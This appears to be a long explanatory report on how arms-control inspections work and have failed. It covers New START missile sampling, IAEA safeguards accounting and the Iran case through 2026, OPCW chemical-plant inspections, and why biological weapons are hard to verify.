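Before leaving, the inspectors checked the building again in case the crew had taken a re-entry vehicle off the missile and left it there. The team leader and an escort signed a report in English and Russian, which recorded what the Russians had declared, what the inspectors had seen and any unresolved questions. The two governments were responsible for judging compliance.

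### What ten missiles a year can catch

A Type One team opened only one missile on each visit to a missile base, so the Americans could see inside at most ten a year. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the negotiations, told senators in 2010 that inspections would deter cheating because each side knew the other could find discrepancies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. The strength of that deterrent depends on how likely a sample of that size was to reveal a violation.

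The earlier calculation for 100 missile sites has a general form. If a country has N missiles, d of them break the rule, and inspectors open n at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

P = 1 − [(N − d)(N − d − 1) … (N − d − n + 1)] ÷ [N(N − 1) … (N − n + 1)]

The fraction is the chance that every missile the inspectors open is legal. If the inspectors draw a new random sample every year and the violations continue, the chance of catching at least one violation within t years is 1 − (1 − P)^t. The table gives results for ten inspections a year.

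| Missiles that break the rule | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 42% | 66% | 93% |
| 20 of 400 | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 50 of 400 | 74% | 93% | over 99% |
| 1 of 400 | 2.5% | 5% | 12% |

The first two rows are almost the same because the share of missiles that break the rule matters much more than the size of the force. Sampling is also better at catching large violations than small ones. A country that added 100 warheads by putting two extra on each of 50 missiles would probably be caught within a year. A country with one overloaded missile would probably go undetected for decades, but it would gain almost nothing. A small number of inspections could therefore meet the American standard of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond.

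Real inspections differed from this model. The Americans picked a base first and then a missile at that base, and used some of their ten visits on bomber bases. They could not open a missile on a submarine at sea. Inspections also left out stored warheads, which New START did not limit, and shorter-range nuclear weapons, which it did not cover.

### How the treaties ended

START I expired on 5 December 2009, at the end of its 15-year term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes. New START did not take effect until February 2011, and inspections could begin only 60 days after that. For about 16 months, neither country had a right to inspect the other's long-range missiles. This gap arose because the negotiators had not finished a replacement in time, not because anyone had found a breach.

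The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over whether a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, violated it. The United States raised concerns about Russian compliance from at least 2013 until it withdrew in 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. Washington said that Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres, where the ban began, while Moscow said that its range was 480 kilometres. American intelligence officials said in 2018 that Russia had flown the missile a long distance from a fixed launcher and a shorter distance from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from fixed test launchers for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so each test looked legal unless someone could show that both used the same missile.

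The right to inspect had ended in 2001, more than a decade earlier. Inspectors might not have helped much anyway, since they had visited only places linked to the old missiles. American intelligence found the new missile without them, but the United States kept much of its evidence secret, and no outside body could decide who was right.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they extended the treaty for five years in February 2021 while inspections were still paused. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume. The United States found Russia in breach in January 2023, and President Putin suspended Russian participation a month later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes a State Department spokesperson who blamed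 Russia's "refusal to facilitate inspection activities". The complaint was about access and did not concern the number of Russian missiles.

New START was in force for 15 years, but inspectors worked for only about nine of them. The public record contains no sign that Russia deceived the inspectors, although successful cheating would leave none. Both sides had met the treaty's limits by the 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

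The inspections ended for political reasons, and the method could not prevent this because every step of a Type One visit needed the host's cooperation, from the landing permit to the crew that opened the silo. The pandemic probably made refusal easier, because Russia only had to decline to restart something that had already stopped. A refusal is at least visible, so the Americans knew at once that they could no longer inspect Russian bases, although they could not know what Russia would do there.

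### Since February 2026

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, so did its ban on interfering with national technical means, which dated back to SALT I. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments discussed a successor.

The six months did not produce a new agreement. Moscow had offered to keep the limits for another year. Washington was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). A source told the paper in August that the two sides were not discussing the subject. In late September the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin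 Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November for the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since the treaty expired. They promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no agreement on weapons. China still wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it accepts limits. China has more than 600 warheads, and the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* (Kang, 2026).

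Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, proposes a new treaty between the United States and Russia that would focus on inspections and information sharing rather than numerical limits. This would restore the part of New START that failed first, and Russia would have to readmit the inspectors it turned away in 2022. Moscow has instead offered to keep the numerical limits.

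## How do inspectors tell whether civilian nuclear material has been diverted?

IAEA inspectors look for signs of diversion, the agency's term for the removal of civilian uranium or plutonium from peaceful use, whereas New START inspectors counted declared weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in the country. Researchers still argue over how much the treaty itself slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but no other preventive regime has kept inspectors at work in so many countries for so long.

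### From declaration to conclusion

Each state first declares its nuclear material and plants to the IAEA. For every plant, the state fills in a questionnaire about the layout, the equipment and how material moves through the plant. Inspectors then visit to check that it was built as described. The IAEA divides the plant into material balance areas, zones where the operator can measure all nuclear material that enters or leaves. The operator keeps accounts for each area, and the state sends the figures to the IAEA.

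Usually once a year, the operator closes the accounts and measures everything on site. Inspectors then work out the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and finds 508 kg at the end, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. That plutonium may be stuck inside pipes, one of the four measurements may have been slightly wrong, or somebody may have taken it. At a power reactor, the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count, so nothing should be missing. At plants that handle powder, liquid or gas, the MUF is almost never exactly zero.

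Accounts cannot show what happens between measurements, so inspectors also use seals and cameras. After measuring a container they seal it, and if the seal is intact on their next visit, they don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras film the places where someone could remove material, such as storage ponds. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record has a gap, inspectors have to measure the material again, and they may never learn what happened during that time.

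During an inspection, the team compares the operator's accounts with the state's reports, counts items, tests some of them with radiation detectors and takes samples for laboratory analysis. The amount of testing depends on the material. For fresh reactor fuel, the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the example of counting the items and testing enough of them to have a 50 per cent chance of finding a gross defect, such as a dummy item.

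The IAEA publishes its conclusions each year, and their wording depends on what it had the right to check. The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT let inspectors in voluntarily. For 2024 the IAEA concluded only that material in "selected facilities" there had stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as the agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the treaty, and the IAEA's conclusions about them cover only the items and plants under safeguards.

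### Eight kilograms, one month

Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how soon they have to notice. The IAEA measures the amount in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched when that share reaches 20 per cent.

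The deadline for noticing depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The conversion times below come from the glossary, and the detection goals from Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
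| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary plants and made the other parts of the weapon. A state this well prepared could make a plutonium core in less than the one month that the IAEA's goal allows for detecting a diversion. Most states would need longer. The IAEA may allow itself more time in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

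### What a large plant can lose

Inspectors' goals are hardest to meet at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates the plutonium. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. If the plant can measure that plutonium to within 1 per cent, its annual accounts have a standard deviation of 80 kg. Even when nobody has taken anything, the material unaccounted for (MUF) will often be 50 or 100 kg above or below zero.

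Inspectors therefore need a threshold for raising the alarm. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent of years, they must set it 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. If somebody steals exactly 132 kg, though, measurement errors will push the MUF below the threshold half the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. The smallest loss that the accounts can reliably reveal is therefore

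3.29 × 1% × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

This is about 33 significant quantities. Marvin Miller, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the same calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg. The IAEA once used this formula to set itself a realistic target, but the term had disappeared from its criteria by 1991. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, suspects that dropping it helped conceal how poorly the method performed.

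Closing the accounts more often makes the errors smaller, because less plutonium passes through the plant in each period.

| Accounting period | Plutonium processed | Uncertainty at 1% | Smallest reliably detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

With weekly accounts, inspectors could probably detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity. A slow theft is harder to detect. Suppose somebody takes 5 kg a month for a year, or 60 kg in all. Each theft has about a 19 per cent chance of pushing the MUF above the monthly alarm threshold of 11 kg, so the chance of at least one alarm over the year is about 91 per cent. But a plant with no theft would also set off at least one alarm in 46 per cent of years, so an alarm would be weak evidence of theft.

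This calculation assumes that each month's errors are independent. If a measuring tank reads 1 per cent high all year, the errors add up instead of cancelling out, and a slow theft could go undetected, just as it could with annual accounts. A study in the files of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, similarly found that inspectors at a plant handling 1,500 kg of plutonium a year could not meet the detection goals for slow diversion unless the designers built in extra features to help them.

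Short accounting periods also require the operator to estimate how much plutonium is inside the pipes and tanks while the plant is running. The British company BNFL said in 2001 that its Thorp plant at Sellafield had a working system for doing this. A feed pipe to one of Thorp's measuring tanks later began to leak, and over about nine months it spilled an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or about 24 significant quantities, into the plant. The plant's safeguards staff were the first to notice something wrong, before any safety alarm went off, but it took them eight months even though nobody was trying to hide the loss.

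A longer dispute took place at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, where plutonium powder settled inside the sealed boxes in which staff handled it. By 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the powder in place, but only with an error of about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kg had been diverted. It asked the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment. By November 1996 it had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg. Inspectors found no theft, but they took years to answer a question they were supposed to answer in a month.

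Cameras, seals and radiation detectors partly make up for measurement error. Plutonium is dangerous to handle, so a reprocessing plant keeps it behind thick walls with few exits, which inspectors can watch. A thief has to get past the cameras as well as falsify the accounts. Critics doubt that this is enough. *Unsafeguardable*, from the American non-proliferation institute NPEC, identifies plants that handle loose material as the hardest for the IAEA to safeguard. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) urges governments to stop the spread of uranium enrichment and reprocessing altogether. These criticisms concern a small number of plants. At ordinary power reactors, inspectors count whole fuel assemblies, so measurement error is hardly a problem.

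### Iraq, North Korea and the search for secret plants

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the nuclear material accounts in order. Their agreement with Iraq mainly limited them to specified points in declared buildings. In 1991 the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found that Iraq's secret weapons programme included a large uranium enrichment effort, part of which was in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

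Iraq also had a plan that would have exploited the timeliness goals. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to build a bomb before inspectors could react. The Gulf War ended that effort. Inspectors checking the accounts would presumably have found the fuel missing at the next inspection, but perhaps too late.

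Inspectors can also check a declaration by dating the plutonium. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples from the plant and its waste, and laboratories dated the separation. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, so about 5 per cent has decayed after one year and about 13 per cent after three. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples had different ages, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium several times.

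The IAEA also saw American satellite photographs of what appeared to be hidden waste stores. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection of the sites, which its agreements already allowed. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The laboratory work could show that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium North Korea was hiding.

Because of these two cases, inspectors now routinely wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can measure the enrichment of a single uranium particle. Enrichment plants shed these particles, which are very hard to clean up completely. A particle enriched to 60 per cent needs an explanation if the plant claims to make fuel enriched to 5 per cent.

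In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, its nuclear fuel cycle research and its factories for equipment such as centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. It must report exports of such equipment too, and inspectors can compare these reports with suppliers' export records. Inspectors can visit places that hold no declared nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples there.

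The IAEA also began to assess each country as a whole instead of one plant at a time. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe this "State-level concept" as the latest main stage in the system's development. Under it, analysts identify the routes by which a state could get material for a bomb and concentrate inspections on them.

If a state has the Protocol in force, the IAEA can eventually conclude that all of the state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. Otherwise, its conclusion covers only the material the state has declared. In the early 2020s, the agency had reached the broader conclusion for 72 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website. It was still evaluating 60 others, and another 45 had no Protocol in force.

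The broader conclusion is still a judgement. Lyman notes that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the Protocol could not guarantee finding every secret site. Lyman also worries that searching for hidden plants draws attention away from accounting at the declared ones, which hold the largest stocks of material.

### Iran and the 2015 deal

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003, after the exposure of an undeclared enrichment plant. It applied the Protocol until February 2006, when the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions, but Iran continued enriching.

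In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran kept the right to enrich uranium, but for 15 years it could not enrich above 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. For the first ten years it could run only about 5,000 centrifuges, all of an old type. It also agreed to stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and to redesign a reactor that could have produced plutonium for a bomb. In return, other governments lifted nuclear-related sanctions. Negotiators chose the limits so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one weapon, instead of two or three months.

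The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors much more access than an ordinary safeguards agreement does. Iran applied the Additional Protocol again and let the IAEA monitor enrichment levels with instruments on the pipes. If Iran objected to a visit to a suspicious site, a procedure limited the delay to 24 days. The IAEA also used cameras to monitor workshops producing rotors and bellows, the centrifuge parts that are hardest to make. This helped with the problem the IAEA had faced in Iraq, because inspectors who know how many rotors a country has made and where they are can work out whether enough are missing for a secret plant.

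The IAEA verified that Iran was carrying out the deal from January 2016 until May 2019. Twice in 2016 Iran's stock of heavy water, a liquid used in certain reactors, slightly exceeded the deal's limit, and Iran sent some abroad. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions, although the inspectors had reported no major violation. A year later Iran began to break the limits in stages, which it announced.

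In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the whole deal, including the Additional Protocol. Some cameras kept recording, but Iran held on to the footage. Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, quotes a warning to the Board from Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that confidence in the agency's continuity of knowledge had fallen significantly. In June 2022 Iran had the equipment removed. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records when inspectors last checked each part of the deal:

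| What inspectors checked | Last check |
|---|---|
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | 27 May to 11 June 2025 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 17 May 2025 |
| Enrichment monitors on the pipes | June 2022 |
| Centrifuge manufacture | February 2021 |
| Production of uranium concentrate from ore | February 2021 |

The last dates for enrichment plants and stocks are later because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement still covered them. So for four years, inspectors could see how much uranium Iran was enriching in its declared plants but not how many centrifuges it was making. The IAEA says it can never reconstruct the missing record of centrifuge production.

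### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors had also found traces of uranium at places Iran never declared, and spent years asking for an explanation. On 12 June 2025 the Board ruled that Iran's failure to cooperate on this breached its safeguards agreement. That day Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States struck three sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

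The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the bombing began. At 60 per cent, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten significant quantities. Inspectors had measured all but 8 kg of this stock and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. Verification at the declared plants had worked almost until the bombing. Through it, other governments had accurate figures for the growing stock, and the dispute was over what to do about it.

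The return of UN sanctions on Iran changed what the IAEA had to check. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich uranium within limits, whereas the restored Security Council resolutions require it to suspend all enrichment. The deal allowed any other party to restore those resolutions without facing a veto. Britain, France and Germany began that procedure in August 2025, shortly before the option expired, and the resolutions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid.

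Inspections resumed briefly. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps for bringing inspectors back. By 19 November inspectors had visited many of the sites that the bombing had missed, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). The next day the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in response (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

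On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its work there. A US-Iranian memorandum in June set out principles for ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. In September the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, but Russia and China can veto any Council action, as Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes.

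As of December 2026, inspectors can see very little in Iran. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they visited only Bushehr in the quarter before the Board's November meeting. They have never seen the new Isfahan plant, and *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (CNA, 2026) reports that they do not know exactly where it is. The agency has not checked the uranium enriched to 60 per cent for about 18 months, although the goal is to check such material monthly.

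When inspectors cannot visit a site, satellite photographs are the main substitute. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes images of damaged buildings and of vehicles moving regularly near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency believes more than 200 kg of the uranium remains at one site. But a photograph cannot show how much uranium is in a tunnel or how far Iran has enriched it.

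If inspectors return, they will face the MUF problem on a national scale. Bombs may have buried, scattered or destroyed some of the uranium. If the inspectors found 380 kg of the 440.9 kg, the missing 61 kg would contain about 37 kg of uranium-235, enough for one bomb. It could be under the rubble or at a site Iran has not declared. Measurements of the ruins might settle the question, but probably not quickly.

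Iran's objection resembles the security requirement in Coe and Vaynman's model, which limits how much inspection a state will accept when the findings could help an attacker. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said in November that the request to see damaged sites was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي: لا نعرف أين مواد إيران النووية* (2026). Grossi replies that Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it. He has proposed that inspectors return gradually, without waiting for a wider political settlement. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, repeated that inspectors could not return to the bombed sites until the IAEA condemned the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* (2026).

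## Why are chemical plants inspected and biological laboratories not?

Few people outside the nuclear industry need enriched uranium, which makes it easier for inspectors to track. But the chemical industry routinely handles chemicals that could go into a weapon, and vaccine makers grow microbes in the same kind of tank that a weapons programme would use. Governments have banned both chemical and biological weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 created no inspection body. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created one, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which now has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

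### Purposes, lists and thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. Under this rule, called the general purpose criterion, chlorine is legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a bomb. The rule also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. The Biological Weapons Convention defines its weapons in a similar way.

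Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, however, so routine checks depend on the treaty's three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The negotiators assigned each chemical to a schedule according to how dangerous it is and how much industry uses it. Routine checks also cover a fourth group, plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

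| Group | Examples | Yearly amount a state must declare | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no civilian use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Over 100 g | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2: limited civilian use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and also a precursor of mustard gas | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
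| Schedule 3: large civilian use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of products | Over 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes |

A state may keep up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The thresholds exempt small users, which makes sense because an army needs tonnes of most chemical agents to affect a battle, although a murderer needs far less.

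### One plant, from declaration to report

Suppose a British ink factory uses 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. The company reports this to the office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero that handles the treaty. Britain sends the OPCW the factory's planned figures before the year begins and the actual figures within 90 days of its end. The department also reports to Parliament each year on declarations, inspections and licences, most recently in its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

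The factory is above the 10-tonne threshold, so inspectors make a first visit to assess its risk and decide how often to return, up to twice a year. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice before each later visit. The managers brief the team for up to three hours on the layout, safety rules and process, and the inspection itself can last four days.

The inspectors follow the chemical through the factory, from the delivery bay to the storage tanks, pipes, reactors and waste treatment area. They also compare the company's records with its declaration. If the factory began the year with 6 tonnes, bought 41 and used 40, it should have 7 left. Nuclear inspectors use the same arithmetic, but the OPCW has no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that counts as one bomb's worth. The team must also check that the factory is making no Schedule 1 chemicals.

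The company may worry that the inspectors will learn its recipes. The treaty therefore allows managed access, which lets the host cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. Chemical analysis can also be limited to protect the company's secrets. Inspectors bring an instrument that compares a sample with the OPCW's library of known chemicals, and they can set it to report only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty, so it doesn't show them the company's other ingredients.

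The team gives the host its preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing and writes a factual report within 10 days. Britain can attach comments, and the report reaches the OPCW's director-general within 30 days of the inspection. The inspectors also record any question they could not settle.

### Who gets a visit

Most inspectable plants belong to the fourth group, which has more than 4,000 sites worldwide. Software picks which ones to inspect at random, with weights for geography and for what the OPCW knows about each plant, so that the plants that matter most are more likely to be chosen. In 2024 and 2025 the OPCW planned 200 industry inspections a year, down from 241 before the pandemic, and 130 of the 200 were for this group. If every site were equally likely to be picked, a plant would have about a 3 per cent chance of a visit each year and a 28 per cent chance over ten years.

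The treaty also caps the number of random visits a year to any one country, counting Schedule 3 plants and the fourth group together. The cap is three plus 5 per cent of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 1,000 sites gets at most 20 visits a year, so inspectors would need at least 50 years to see them all. No routine visit is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme.

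The negotiators expected routine visits to miss hidden sites, so they added challenge inspections. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that it is frivolous or abusive. Inspectors then give 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country. The host can limit what they see under rules for managed access, but it must let them into the site within 108 hours of their landing.

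No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW still trains its staff to carry one out. The accuser has to name a place, which may reveal what its spies know. The accused then has up to five days to remove evidence, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. Accused governments can also retaliate with requests of their own. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019) counts investigations and special inspections among the underused tools of the treaties on weapons of mass destruction. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but it weakens the longer no government requests one.

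### Destroyed stockpiles and later attacks

The OPCW's clearest success is overseeing the destruction of the weapons that states declared. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors watched the destruction at each site. The United States destroyed the last of these weapons in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. By late 2025 inspectors had made 3,518 visits to weapons sites, and states had destroyed 74 former weapons factories and converted 23 to peaceful use, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

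Those figures cover only what states declared. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. They survived, but a woman who came into contact with the poison that summer died. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret and Russia had never declared.

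Novichok agents were not on any schedule in 2018, so no plant would have had to declare making them under Schedule 1. The general purpose criterion still made the Salisbury attack a violation, and member states added the agents to Schedule 1 in 2019. Britain invited OPCW experts to Salisbury instead of requesting a challenge inspection. The experts took their own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed the British identification of the poison, but the experts did not say who had made it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack, an accusation Russia denies.

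In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the nerve agent used in Salisbury and a chemical believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

Syria was a larger failure. It joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped remove and destroy them. But the Syrian air force went on dropping chlorine, and in April 2017 it used sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

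OPCW experts had doubted the Syrian declaration from the start. Over 11 years they raised 26 problems with it, and 19 remained unresolved in March 2025, according to the UN Security Council meeting record *The situation in the Middle East* (2025). The unresolved problems involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared. Other OPCW teams established which attacks used chemical weapons and, in several cases, that Syrian forces were responsible, but they could not make Syria stop.

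The experts got better access only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. In the following year they visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and collected 19 samples and over 6,000 documents, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

The OPCW's staff also cannot open an investigation on their own. The Director-General told the Executive Council in October 2025 that only member states can take decisive action on credible allegations, and that such allegations were growing (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). Ukraine, for example, asked the OPCW in July 2025 to investigate alleged Russian use of chemical weapons, according to a press digest by IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute.

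### Why a germ weapons plant looks like a vaccine plant

Inspectors at a chemical plant can check how many tonnes came in and went out. This method is much less useful at a biological laboratory because living things multiply. A bacterium that divides every half-hour could in principle produce about 280 trillion descendants in a day. An inspector who finds every vial in the freezer has learned little, because somebody could have taken a few cells from one without leaving a noticeable gap. A state that can grow a new stockpile within weeks also doesn't need to keep one.

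Equipment doesn't reliably show whether a laboratory is making weapons either. Vaccine makers grow microbes in tanks called fermenters, then concentrate and dry them, and a weapons programme can use the same machines. Brewers and makers of biological pesticides use fermenters too. Military laboratories may lawfully keep small amounts of dangerous germs to test vaccines and detectors. Lawful work is therefore hard to distinguish from weapons work, and the clearest sign of a weapon may be what the staff intend.

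Iraq showed how hard it is to detect biological weapons production, even for inspectors with exceptional powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told United Nations inspectors that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed, but the plant had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin for weapons. The best evidence came from foreign suppliers. According to their records, Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, and it could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995, four years after inspections began, Iraq admitted that it had made the agents.

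### The hidden Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official texts of the Biological Weapons Convention. Within about two years of signing, it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on medicines and vaccines. The whole weapons programme covered anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and by some estimates employed about 60,000 people at its peak.

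In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty gave no one the right to inspect the site. Members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts then obtained visits to four sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some rooms. But the visitors saw huge fermenters and a chamber for testing explosives, and left convinced that the programme was military. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia, Britain and the United States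 agreed that year on further visits, but the arrangement lapsed before Russia opened its military laboratories.

These visits support both sides of the later argument over inspections. Experts could recognise a very large programme within days despite obstruction, but they knew where to go because a defector had told them.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

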